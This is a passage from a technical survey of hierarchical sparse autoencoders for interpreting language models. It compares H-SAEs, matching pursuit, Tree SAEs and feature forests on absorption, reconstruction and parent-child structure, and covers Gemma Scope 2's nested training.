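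The top level is an ordinary TopK SAE. Each of its latents is also an "expert", a term from networks that run only a few of their many sub-networks on any input. Expert $j$ has a matrix $\boldsymbol{\Pi}_j^{\text{down}}$ that projects the activation into a subspace of 4 or 8 dimensions, a tiny SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents in that subspace, and a matrix $\boldsymbol{\Pi}_j^{\text{up}}$ that converts the result back to full size. The reconstruction is

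$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in T_k(\mathbf{x})} \left( z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \boldsymbol{\Pi}_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j\!\left(\boldsymbol{\Pi}_j^{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{x}\right) \right)$$

where $T_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of the $k$ most active experts, $z_j$ is the strength of expert $j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its decoder direction. Each tiny SAE keeps only its strongest sublatent. In the main experiments $k$ was 32, so up to 32 experts and 32 sublatents were active on each token.

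One expert fires on words about marriage, including the Hindi word "Shaadi", and has sublatents for divorce and engagement. On "divorce", the expert adds the marriage direction and the sublatent adds whatever distinguishes divorce from marriage. A sublatent can fire only when its expert does, so the marriage expert always fires when its divorce sublatent does.

The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{top}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

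The second term is the error when only the experts' own directions are used, without sublatents. Without this term, the experts could act only as switches for their sublatents. The first two terms form a nested loss with two levels, with a weight of only 0.1 on the shorter level. The third term pushes each expert's encoder direction to be perpendicular to every other expert's decoder direction, to discourage several experts from learning the same concept. The fourth term is a small L1 penalty. In small experiments on Gemma's output word vectors, removing either of the last two terms made no obvious difference to the latents, but the third term kept the share of dead latents well below 1%.

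### Counting the computation

Most of an ordinary SAE's compute goes into the encoder. An H-SAE's encoder checks every expert but only the sublatents of the 32 active ones. For one activation of 2,304 numbers, with 16,384 experts, 4-dimensional subspaces and 16 sublatents per expert, the multiplications are roughly:

| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Encode the top level | 37.7 million |
| Project into 32 subspaces | 295,000 |
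| Encode and decode within the subspaces | at most 4,000 |
| Project back to full size | 295,000 |
| Decode the top level | 74,000 |

The sublatents add about 1.6% to the compute. An ordinary SAE with the same number of directions (278,528, counting experts and sublatents) would need 642 million multiplications to encode the same activation, 17 times as many.

The saving in memory is smaller. Each expert's two projection matrices contain 18,432 numbers, four times as many as its encoder and decoder directions combined, so this H-SAE has about five times as many weights as its top level alone. It still has less than a third as many weights as the ordinary SAE with 278,528 latents.

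### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs and ordinary TopK SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which they collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs had lower reconstruction error and downstream loss at every size. With 64 sublatents per expert, an H-SAE did about as well as an ordinary SAE that needed four times the compute.

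Since the top level accounts for nearly all the compute, that ordinary SAE had about four times as many latents as the H-SAE had experts. An expert's 64 sublatents therefore helped about as much as three more ordinary latents would have. That is a good gain for very little compute, but far less than one might expect from 64 sublatents.

The comparison also favours the H-SAE because both designs had 32 active top-level latents, and the H-SAE could add 32 sublatents. By the description-length formula, with 7 bits for each strength, an expert in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 21 bits and its sublatent another 11. The H-SAE therefore uses 1,024 bits per token for 32 pairs, and the ordinary SAE uses 672. An ordinary SAE with about 49 active latents would also use 1,024 bits and would be a fairer baseline. The true difference in bits is somewhat smaller, because many sublatents fire at close to zero.

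On *SAEBench*'s first-letter test, the H-SAE had less absorption than the ordinary SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary widened. Muchane and colleagues did not compare the H-SAE with a Matryoshka SAE, so these results don't show which kind of hierarchy works better.

They also tested for duplicate latents, such as separate ones for French and English full stops. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Their measure counts the latents that appear in only one of the two lists. Converted into latents that appear in both, the averages are:

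| Languages | Ordinary SAE, shared out of 8 | H-SAE, shared out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| English and Spanish | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| English and German | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| French and Spanish | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| French and German | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Spanish and German | 3.4 | 4.3 |

For every pair, the H-SAE shares 0.7 to 0.9 more latents out of eight. This suggests that its top level is somewhat more general, though most of the strongest latents still differ between English and the other languages.

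The evidence that people can understand the latents consists mostly of examples. Muchane and colleagues avoided automated interpretability scores because earlier work had found them misleading, especially for abstract latents. In one example, on a token about the creator of the Smurfs, the H-SAE combined a latent for words that sound like "pay", a sublatent for "Pey" and a latent for comic books. None of the ordinary SAE's 32 active latents represented comic books.

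### Limits of the experts

The gate prevents absorption only within an expert. When a child is a sublatent of its parent's expert, absorption saves nothing, because the limit of 32 applies to experts and the two together take up one place, just as a single merged latent would. But thousands of words begin with S, and an "S" expert has room for at most 64 of them. Most of these words, if they have latents at all, must be separate top-level experts, where absorbing the S direction still frees a place.

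The H-SAE also allows only one active sublatent per expert at a time. This suits categories whose members exclude one another, such as dog breeds. It works less well for the researchers' "airports" expert, because its sublatents include one for US airports and one for airport size, which could both apply to the same airport. Each sublatent belongs to one expert, so a concept with several parents needs a separate copy under each.

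The experts may also hedge. In the earlier two-feature example, a lone latent leans about 13 degrees from the parent towards the child. In a Matryoshka SAE the error of the full dictionary limits this lean, but in an H-SAE the sublatents can compensate for it. One sublatent can remove the unwanted bit of child, firing at 0.23 when the parent occurs alone, while another fires at 0.74 when the child is present. The reconstruction is then perfect even though the expert's direction is wrong, so only the small L1 penalty discourages the lean. This prediction follows from the loss, but nobody appears to have tested it. It could partly explain why Grandien and colleagues found H-SAE parents on CLIP hard to interpret.

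### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit is a signal-processing algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues used it as the encoder of an SAE, which they tested on MNIST digits. They also tested it on hierarchies and larger models in *From Flat to Hierarchical*.

The encoder starts with the whole activation as its residual, $\mathbf{r}_0 = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}$, and repeats three steps:

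1. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the residual: $j_t = \arg\max_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_{t-1}$.
2. Set its strength to that inner product: $z_t = \mathbf{d}_{j_t} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{t-1}$.
3. Subtract its contribution: $\mathbf{r}_t = \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - z_t\,\mathbf{d}_{j_t}$.

The encoder reuses the decoder's unit-length directions, so the SAE has about half as many weights as an ordinary one.

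This helps when latents have similar directions. Suppose $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9, $\mathbf{c}$ is perpendicular to both, and the input is $\mathbf{a} + 0.5\,\mathbf{c}$. The input's inner products with $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are 1, 0.9 and 0.5. A TopK SAE with the same encoder and decoder directions and two active latents would pick $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ and miss $\mathbf{c}$. Matching pursuit picks $\mathbf{a}$, subtracts it to leave $0.5\,\mathbf{c}$, and then picks $\mathbf{c}$. An ordinary SAE can avoid some of these mistakes by learning encoder directions that differ from its decoder directions, but it still computes every latent's activation from the original input.

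After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the latent just chosen, and its squared length has fallen by $z_t^2$:

$$\|\mathbf{r}_t\|_2^2 = \|\mathbf{r}_{t-1}\|_2^2 - z_t^2$$

More steps therefore never make the reconstruction worse, and researchers can choose the number of active latents after training. A TopK SAE's reconstruction may get worse when the model uses more latents than in training. The residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the most recent latent, because subtracting a later one can bring back a little of an earlier one. In practice, the researchers found that the residual was nearly perpendicular to all the earlier latents too.

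### Conditional orthogonality

The usual justification for SAEs assumes that all features are nearly perpendicular. *From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces this with a condition for hierarchies. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of concept $i$, a dictionary is conditionally orthogonal when

$$\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

Concepts on the same level may have similar directions, but concepts on different levels must be exactly perpendicular. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" can be similar, but both must be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". The "mammal" vector must therefore represent only what distinguishes mammals from other animals, since the full vector for "mammal" includes the "animal" direction.

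The researchers call this definition a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' finding, but it is stricter. The original finding relates a parent to its own children, whereas this definition also requires "mammal" to be perpendicular to "vehicle" if the two are on different levels. Each level would then need its own share of the model's dimensions, and no study of language models has found such a clean division.

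Matching pursuit only loosely meets the condition. The latents it picks for one input tend to be nearly perpendicular. But it doesn't assign latents to levels, and it can pick the same latent first for one input and fifth for another.

### The synthetic tree

To compare designs, the researchers adapted the toy tree from the Matryoshka paper. Eleven of its 20 features are parents, and three of those have three children each. Each input contains one parent and at most one of its children, for an average of 1.36 features. The researchers then made siblings increasingly similar and looked at what each SAE learned:

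| Similarity between siblings | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Children absorb parents | Sometimes avoids absorption, but siblings point away from one another | Recovers every feature |
| 0.3 | Children absorb parents | Inconsistent | Recovers every feature |
| 0.6 | Capture some sibling similarity | Misses sibling similarity | Recovers part of the structure |
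| 0.9 | Capture a little sibling similarity | Poor | Keeps the hierarchy, loses sibling similarity |

The Matryoshka SAE's sibling latents point away from one another because their parent latents lean, as in Nabeshima's toy tree. The Matryoshka SAE also failed in two of the four runs that the researchers show at zero similarity. Shorter training may have contributed, since it ran for 15,000 steps instead of the 40,000 in Bussmann and colleagues' version of the experiment.

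A more important difference is how the SAEs were kept sparse. The ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had to reach an average of 1.36 active latents. Matching pursuit had no such target and kept adding latents until the residual was nearly gone or the set of active latents stopped changing. Absorption therefore offered it much less benefit in this experiment.

### One input with a parent and a child

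A small calculation separates the effect of the encoder from the effect of the sparsity limit. Take a dictionary with three directions of length one: the parent $\mathbf{p}$, the child $\mathbf{c}$, and their merged direction $(\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$. The inner products at the first step are:

| Input | Parent | Child | Merged | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | Parent |
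| Parent and child | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | Merged |

The merged latent reconstructs the second input exactly, so the residual is zero. The parent latent therefore fires when the parent is alone but not when the child is present, which is absorption. Greedy encoding doesn't prevent absorption, and it favors a merged latent when the dictionary has one.

The merged latent can fire first even when the two features are not equally strong. If the parent has strength 1 and the child strength $b \le 1$, this happens whenever $(1 + b)/\sqrt{2} > 1$, which means $b$ is above about 0.41. At $b = 0.8$, the merged latent fires at 1.27 and leaves a residual of $0.1\,(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c})$. The parent latent then fires at only 0.1, although the parent is present at full strength.

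Whether training would produce the merged latent depends on how many steps the encoder may take. With one step and a dictionary of two latents, the parent and merged directions reconstruct every input perfectly, while the parent and child directions leave an error whenever both features occur. With two steps, both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. In a real model, the encoder has a limited number of steps to represent many features, so merging would free a step for another feature, as it does in a TopK SAE. The tree experiment shows that training can find the right features when steps are plentiful. In 2026, researchers tested matching pursuit directly on parent and child pairs.

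### Digits, images and captions

On MNIST, Costa and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,000 latents and ten active per digit. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions and kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other designs levelled off. Its first steps tended to pick latents that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes.

The first latent chosen is the one that removes the most error, and a merged pattern often removes more than any of its parts, as in the calculation above. The latents are therefore ordered by how much error they remove, which need not match how general they are. The researchers describe the order as a hierarchy from coarse to fine, but a whole "7" can be chosen before a stroke that several digits share, even though the "7" is the more specific pattern.

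On four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, matching pursuit again explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its dictionaries contained more near-duplicates, yet the latents it picked for any one input overlapped less. A preliminary experiment on a small TinyStories model found the same pattern but did not measure absorption.

In CLIP and three similar models, ordinary SAEs tend to learn separate latents for images and captions. The researchers scored each latent by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its averages on images and captions. A score of 1 means the latent fires only on images, and 0 means it fires only on captions. Most latents in ordinary SAEs scored near 0 or 1, while many matching pursuit latents scored in between. The researchers suggest that matching pursuit's early steps remove what is specific to images or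 captions and leave a residual that the two share. An intermediate score shows that a latent fires on both, but not that it means the same thing in both.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, on their artificial data, matching pursuit explained the most variance of the five designs but matched the true features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs showed the reverse pattern. This contrasts with the tree experiment, but here matching pursuit had a fixed number of steps and far fewer latents than features.

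They then packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which makes unrelated features overlap more. At an L0 of 25, as overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, while matching pursuit explained more but matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps. After subtracting the main latents, it can search the whole dictionary for any latent that resembles the remainder, whether or not its feature is present.

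That finding complicates the results on vision models, because accidental overlaps could also raise variance explained. *From Flat to Hierarchical* treats higher variance explained as indirect evidence that matching pursuit reaches features that ordinary encoders can't. The paper presents the design as a tool for studying hierarchies, not as a better SAE, and warns that it may suit other kinds of structure poorly.

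Chanin (2025), in *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained two matching pursuit SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0s. The matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better, but he saw no evidence that they were better for practical tasks, and he advised against using them as a first choice for interpreting language models.

Matching pursuit SAEs are also slow. In a comment on the forum post in which Karvonen and colleagues announced *SAEBench*, Chanin noted that each step of matching pursuit takes as much compute as the entire encoding in an ordinary SAE, so 40 active latents need about 40 times the encoding compute. Storing the inner products between all pairs of latents would greatly reduce the compute needed for later steps, but a dictionary of 65,536 latents has 4.3 billion of these products, and they change every time training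 updates the dictionary.

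## Trees with gated parents and children, 2026

Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs do not record which latents are parents and which are children. Researchers usually work this out after training by checking which latents fire together. In May 2026, *Tree SAE* argued that this method finds false parent-child relationships, and introduced an SAE that builds a tree of parents and children into its dictionary during training. Three months earlier, *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) had proposed another kind of tree.

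### Activation coverage and two false families

The usual check is activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires:

$$S_{\text{cov}}(p, c) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which } p \text{ and } c \text{ both fire}}{\text{number of tokens on which } c \text{ fires}}$$

The studies of CLIP used a version of coverage that weights each of the child's firings by its strength. A pair whose coverage is above some threshold counts as parent and child. High coverage shows that the parent is broad enough to include the child, but not that the two have related meanings.

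The first false family in *Tree SAE* has a parent that fires on 20% of test tokens. Its direction is close to the first principal component of the activations, and the researchers found no meaning in the tokens that activate it. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents had perfect coverage with it, meaning that it fired whenever they did. A latent that fired on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of a child's firings, so this parent must fire on the kinds of token that activate the children. Dividing coverage by the parent's overall firing rate would at least stop very frequent latents from looking like ideal parents.

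That correction wouldn't help with the second family. Its parent fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of the latents it covers perfectly fire on more specific time words, including one for Monday, but a third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fires weakly on those political tokens, and coverage counts a weak firing the same as a strong one.

Cosine similarity between the two latents' activations, which Nabeshima's browser used, has the same weakness because it ignores scale. If the time latent fires at 0.1 on every political token and the political latent fires at 5, the similarity on those tokens is 1.

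Both parents come from Tree SAEs, so the examples also count against the new design. The researchers found a similar pair in a Matryoshka SAE, with coverage above 0.98. But in a TopK SAE, all five of the children they examined that had coverage above 0.98 were related to their parent. Coverage is therefore often informative, and these examples don't show how often it is misleading.

### The reconstruction condition

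The proposed remedy is a second test, which requires the parent and the child to both help reconstruct the child's concept. Let $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ be the direction of that concept, and let $\mathbf{d}_c$ and $\mathbf{d}_p$ be the two decoder directions, all of length one. The reconstruction score is

$$S_{\text{res}}(p, c) = \min\left(\mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\; \mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\right)$$

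To estimate $\mathbf{d}_c^*$, the researchers train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens. The probe for the Monday latent is similar to the decoder directions of both the Monday latent and the time latent. The probe for the political latent has little similarity to the time latent, so that pair gets a low score.

Coverage is still needed alongside the new condition. Another latent, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes, was slightly more similar to the Monday probe than the time latent was. Choosing the parent by reconstruction score alone would therefore have placed Monday under numerical prefixes.

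Relying on a probe is a weakness. In the first-letter test, the probe's labels come from spelling, but here they are the child latent's own firings, so if that latent merges two concepts, the probe learns the merged concept. The condition tests whether a parent suits the child latent, not whether the child latent matches a feature of the model.

A good probe can also reject a true family. In the earlier two-feature example, the activations are $\mathbf{0}$, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. Suppose the SAE has learned $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ perfectly. The best probe direction for separating $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ from the other two is $\mathbf{c}$ alone, so the parent's similarity to the probe and the reconstruction score are both 0. If the probe is replaced by the average activation with the child minus the average without it, the direction is about $0.79\,\mathbf{p}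 + \mathbf{c}$ and the score is 0.62.

The researchers noticed a related problem with the child's encoder direction, which also detects the child. It has low similarity to the parent's decoder direction, so they could not use it in place of a probe. A low score can reflect how the probe was fitted, although probes on real activations rarely separate cases as cleanly as in the example, and the true parents ranked near the top in the paper's cases.

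### How a Tree SAE works

A Tree SAE divides its dictionary into two or four levels (the paper calls them privilege layers, though they are unrelated to the language model's layers). Each latent has one parent, which can be any latent in an earlier level or an imaginary root that is always active. If $a(i)$ is the parent of latent $i$, the latent's final activation is

$$f_i^*(\mathbf{x}) = f_i(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[f_{a(i)}^*(\mathbf{x}) > 0\right]$$

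The last factor is 1 if the parent fires and 0 if it doesn't. If a feature doesn't fire, none of its descendants can.

Training uses the cumulative loss of a Matryoshka SAE, with the levels as prefixes. The method differs from a Matryoshka SAE in its gate, its assignment of parents, and its separate limit on active latents for each level. The researchers took the limits from Matryoshka SAEs of the same shape. With two levels and an L0 of 32, for example, 26 active latents came from the first level and 6 from the second. At least 20 of the 26 therefore fire without a child, so most of a token's description remains general.

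### Moving dead children to new parents

Because of the gate, a child whose parent rarely fires on anything the child could help with never activates, so it receives no training and dies. Tree SAE therefore moves dead latents (those that have not fired in the last 10 million tokens) to other parents, at first every 3,000 training steps and later at longer intervals of up to 10,000.

The method measures each possible parent's capacity, which is the total training loss on the inputs that activate it. If a parent has capacity $C$ and $k$ children, each child's share is $C/k$. The method chooses how many children each parent gets so that the smallest share is as large as possible. It does this by assigning child slots one at a time, always to the parent where the new child's share would be largest.

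Suppose parents A, B and C have capacities of 120, 50 and 35, and there are five children to place:

| Place | Share if A takes it | Share if B takes it | Share if C takes it | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 50 | 35 | A |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 35 | A |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 35 | B |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 35 | C |

The best allocation gives A three children and B and C one each. If A currently has one child, and B and C each have one living and one dead child, both dead latents move to A. The smallest share rises from 17.5 to 35. Living children stay where they are, even if the best allocation would place them elsewhere.

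A latent's capacity does not depend on its meaning. If the average loss per token is the same, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens has 200 times the capacity of one that fires on 0.1%. Very frequent latents therefore get the most children, which may be how a meaningless latent ends up with many. A child has to become relevant to its new parent through later training.

In a four-level SAE with an L0 of 32, reassignment kept the share of dead latents close to zero from step 40,000 onward. Without it, 8% of third-level latents were still dead. That experiment also applied, at every level, the loss term for reviving dead latents. The main SAEs applied it only at the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Halfway through training, the researchers attach any remaining dead latents to the root, where they can fire freely. Even so, they report that Tree SAEs have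 more dead latents than other designs.

### Comparison with three other designs

The researchers trained Tree, Matryoshka, matching pursuit and TopK SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 latents and 500 million tokens. L0 ranged from 32 to 80, though matching pursuit had only an upper limit on active latents. The outcomes were:

| Measure | Tree SAE | Matching pursuit SAE |
|---|---|---|
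| Absorption and splitting | Close to Matryoshka, better than TopK | Much worse than TopK |
| Composition (similarity between latents) | Slightly worse than Matryoshka, much better than TopK | Worse than TopK |
| Variance explained and downstream loss | Better than Matryoshka and TopK | Best |
| Automated interpretability | Close to Matryoshka | Worst |
| Related parent and child pairs | Most | Far fewer than Tree SAE |

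The reconstruction result is unexpected, since a nested loss usually makes reconstruction worse than TopK's and the gate adds another restriction. The absorption result is less of an advance, because Matryoshka SAEs do about as well without a tree. At 6,144 latents and an L0 of 8, Tree SAEs beat Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and composition, but at 49,152 latents and an L0 of 64 the two were about equal.

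The last row of the table contains the main claim. For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of the dictionary and took up to five children of each. A pair passed if both latents were among the five most similar to the child's probe. A random latent has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in that group, so passing is good evidence that the parent and child are related.

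In a Tree SAE, the built-in links passed the test slightly more often than links inferred from activations. The inferred links passed far more often than those in the other designs, so the improvement is partly in the latents. But the test uses the same reconstruction condition that the researchers designed the loss to satisfy, and it depends on the probe in the same way.

An independent baseline would make such tests more convincing. *HiPACE* measures structure over whole families of related concepts and compares the result with families whose siblings are randomized. It chooses the measure on one set of families and confirms it on a held-out set.

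### What the gate guarantees

In a Tree SAE, a child can fire only when its parent does, so every built-in pair has a coverage of 1. High coverage therefore isn't evidence that the tree is right. The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues also guarantees this coverage, and Grandien and colleagues found little meaning in its families on image models.

As in an H-SAE, the gate prevents full absorption between a parent and its own child. But a parent can open the gate with a tiny activation, which may explain the political tokens under the time latent.

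Suppose an activation is one unit of the child's direction, and the parent's direction is perpendicular to it. With two levels, the choices are:

| Parent's activation | First-level error | Second-level error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, so the child is silent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1, so the child can fire | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 |

A parent that fires weakly on an unrelated token nearly halves the loss, unless another latent would make better use of its place among the active latents. The researchers analysed a single parent and child and concluded that the cumulative loss leads either to a high reconstruction score or to a parent that learns the child's concept. A real parent also has to serve its other children, so it may do neither. They acknowledge that the finished trees still contain unrelated parent-child pairs.

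The gate also prevents a latent from firing when one of its ancestors wrongly fails to fire. If each of a latent's three ancestors fires on 90% of the tokens it should, and their misses are independent, the latent can fire on at most 73% of the tokens it should. Without the gate, the latent could still detect its concept on the tokens its ancestors missed.

Some of the trees look sensible. One parent, for adjectives before a noun, has children for words such as "subsequent" and "various", and another separates company names from a broader latent for entities. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so they don't seem to be copies of one another. However, the small limit on active latents in the later levels makes siblings less likely to fire together.

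### A forest of linked SAEs

Luo and colleagues build a tree without gates. They call their design HSAE (not to be confused with H-SAE) and also describe it as a feature forest. It consists of four SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. The SAEs are trained together, but each must reconstruct the activation on its own with an L0 of 50.

Every 5,000 steps, each latent takes as its parent the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. Two additions to training then bring each parent closer to its children:

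- A penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the squared difference between the parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions.
- A random swap, in which the children's contributions replace the parent's 5% of the time.

In the forest, children therefore replace their parent, whereas in a Tree SAE they add to it. A "Monday" latent in a Tree SAE only has to supply what distinguishes Monday from other times, but in the forest it must also supply the general time direction, because its SAE works alone. If the parent contributes $\mathbf{p}$ and the child $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, the penalty is smallest when the child loses $\mathbf{c}$, the part that makes it specific. Luo and colleagues found that setting the penalty weight too high reduced the variance explained.

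Because nothing forces a parent to fire, coverage is informative here. Luo and colleagues compared the forest with four separately trained SAEs that they linked afterwards by the same rule:

| Model and layer | Coverage in the forest | Coverage with links added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
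| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Joint training helps only moderately. A child still fires without its parent 20% to 25% of the time on Gemma and about 65% of the time on Qwen. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the mismatches come from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

The forest reconstructs activations almost as well as the separate SAE. At 16,384 latents on layer 13 of Gemma, the forest explained 71.0% of the variance and the separate SAE explained 71.2%. The forest's absorption score was 0.08, compared with 0.16 for the separate SAE. At 2,048 latents, both absorption scores were below 0.02. However, reading all four levels of the forest takes about 200 active latents per token, so it does not give a single short description.

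Luo and colleagues also tested how well a parent's firings can be predicted by assuming that it fires whenever any of its children does. The number of wrong predictions was 36.1 for the separate SAEs and 21.3 for the forest. Without the penalty, the forest had 29.7, so the penalty accounts for more than half of the improvement. Giving every latent a parent raised the forest's number from 21.3 to 24.0, which supports leaving some latents out of the tree.

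Qwen3-Max, a language model, also judged 5,000 pairs by reading text that activates each latent, and found valid parent-child relationships more often in the forest than in the linked SAEs. Unlike coverage, this test checks meaning, but it relies mostly on the strongest activations, so it could miss an unrelated context in which the parent fires weakly.

### One parent, several parents and softer gates

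The three designs assign parents differently:

| Design | How a child gets its parent | Can the child fire without it? |
|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | Belongs to one expert from the start | No |
| Feature forest | Picks the most similar latent in the next smaller SAE, every 5,000 steps | Yes |
| Tree SAE | Starts with an assigned parent, and moves only if dead | No |

All of them allow at most one parent per child, although concepts such as "dog" have several. Grandien and colleagues linked latents by coverage on CLIP and allowed several parents. They found 3,011 links among the 2,120 latents of a plain TopK SAE. A tree has fewer links than latents, so many of these latents had more than one parent, even after they removed links that skipped a generation. Some links may be false, since they rest on coverage. Grandien and colleagues suggest fixing only the upper part of a hierarchy during training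 and discovering the rest afterwards.

The Tree SAE researchers suggest a soft gate as a possible remedy for dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data has a similar option, which multiplies a child's strength by the ratio of its parent's current strength to the parent's average strength. They think the default, in which a child's strength doesn't depend on its parent's, may be unrealistic for many concepts. In an SAE, a gate of this kind would also make weak firings of the parent less useful. If the time latent usually fires at 5 but now fires at 0.1, the political latent would fire at only 2% of its strength.

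## Nested dictionaries in released model suites and applied work, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 language models, and trained them with a nested loss. Other researchers have trained both nested and ordinary SAEs on protein models and on a shopping recommender, and nesting brought no clear gain.

### Gemma Scope 2

The collection covers five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it, roughly five times as much as for the first *Gemma Scope*. Besides SAEs, the collection contains transcoders, similar networks that predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input.

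In its announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind says it used Matryoshka training because this helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves certain flaws in the first *Gemma Scope*. Absorption is presumably one of these flaws, since Chanin and colleagues first measured it on the first suite's SAEs.

The *Gemma Scope 2* technical report (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives few details of the nesting. It prints an ordinary JumpReLU loss with a penalty that pushes L0 towards a target, and includes no prefix lengths or weights. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses these SAEs in much of its work, describes the loss as a weighted sum over several prefixes. Chanin writes that, to his knowledge, the training draws new prefix lengths log-uniformly at each step. A length between 1,000 and 2,000 would then be as likely as one between 10,000 and 20,000. This favours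 short prefixes less strongly than the distribution Nabeshima used.

McDougall and colleagues measure reconstruction, downstream loss, firing frequency and interpretability, but not absorption. They do not compare their SAEs with those in the first *Gemma Scope* or with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 3. They list the question of whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem. The release includes dictionaries of about a million latents, 16 times as wide as any in the published tests of nesting on Gemma 2, so an absorption score at that size would have been valuable.

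Even with nesting, the team still trained separate residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents at four layers of each model. Someone who wants a small dictionary can therefore download a small SAE instead of cutting down a large one. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one model's SAEs, recommends the two middle sizes and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

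### Firing frequency and the order of latents

The technical report's only measurement of nesting is how often latents fire. McDougall and colleagues expected early latents to fire more often, because frequent firing raises a latent's contribution to reconstruction. They do in SAEs trained on the 1-billion-parameter model, although not in strict order. This confirms that the nested loss puts important latents first. It provides little evidence about absorption, because a latent that fires often can still fail to fire on some inputs where its feature is present.

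The team also penalised latents that fire very often, and a strong version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This may work against the purpose of nesting for the most general features, because if a parent feature is present on 25% of tokens, as in the earlier two-feature example, no single latent could fire on all of them.

McDougall and colleagues found a practical use for the ordering when they built crosscoders, which are SAEs that read and reconstruct several layers at once. Crosscoders are expensive to train from scratch, so the team assembled a starting point from finished single-layer SAEs. They first joined the opening prefixes of the SAEs for each layer, but this picked latents from different layers that represented much the same concept. Their solution has three steps:

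1. Start with the earliest layer and take a prefix of its latents.
2. For each latent taken, find the most similar latent in each later layer's SAE and cross it off. Similarity here is the dot product of the early latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction.
3. Move to the next layer and take a prefix of the latents that remain.

Training then began with a high target L0, which fell to the intended value over 50,000 steps. The decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their starting values, so the single-layer latents were a good approximation of the crosscoder's final latents. The team did not test whether this required nesting. Sorting an ordinary SAE's latents by importance after training, as Peter and Søgaard do, might also have produced usable prefixes.

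### Smaller projects

For *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated interpretability scores, researchers trained their own BatchTopK, ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on the language model Apertus-8B. The group sizes they list (6,144, 14,336 and 30,720) match the middle three of Bussmann and colleagues' five prefix lengths. The Matryoshka SAE was trained for 300,000 steps and the BatchTopK SAE for 140,000, so differences between the two may not be due to nesting.

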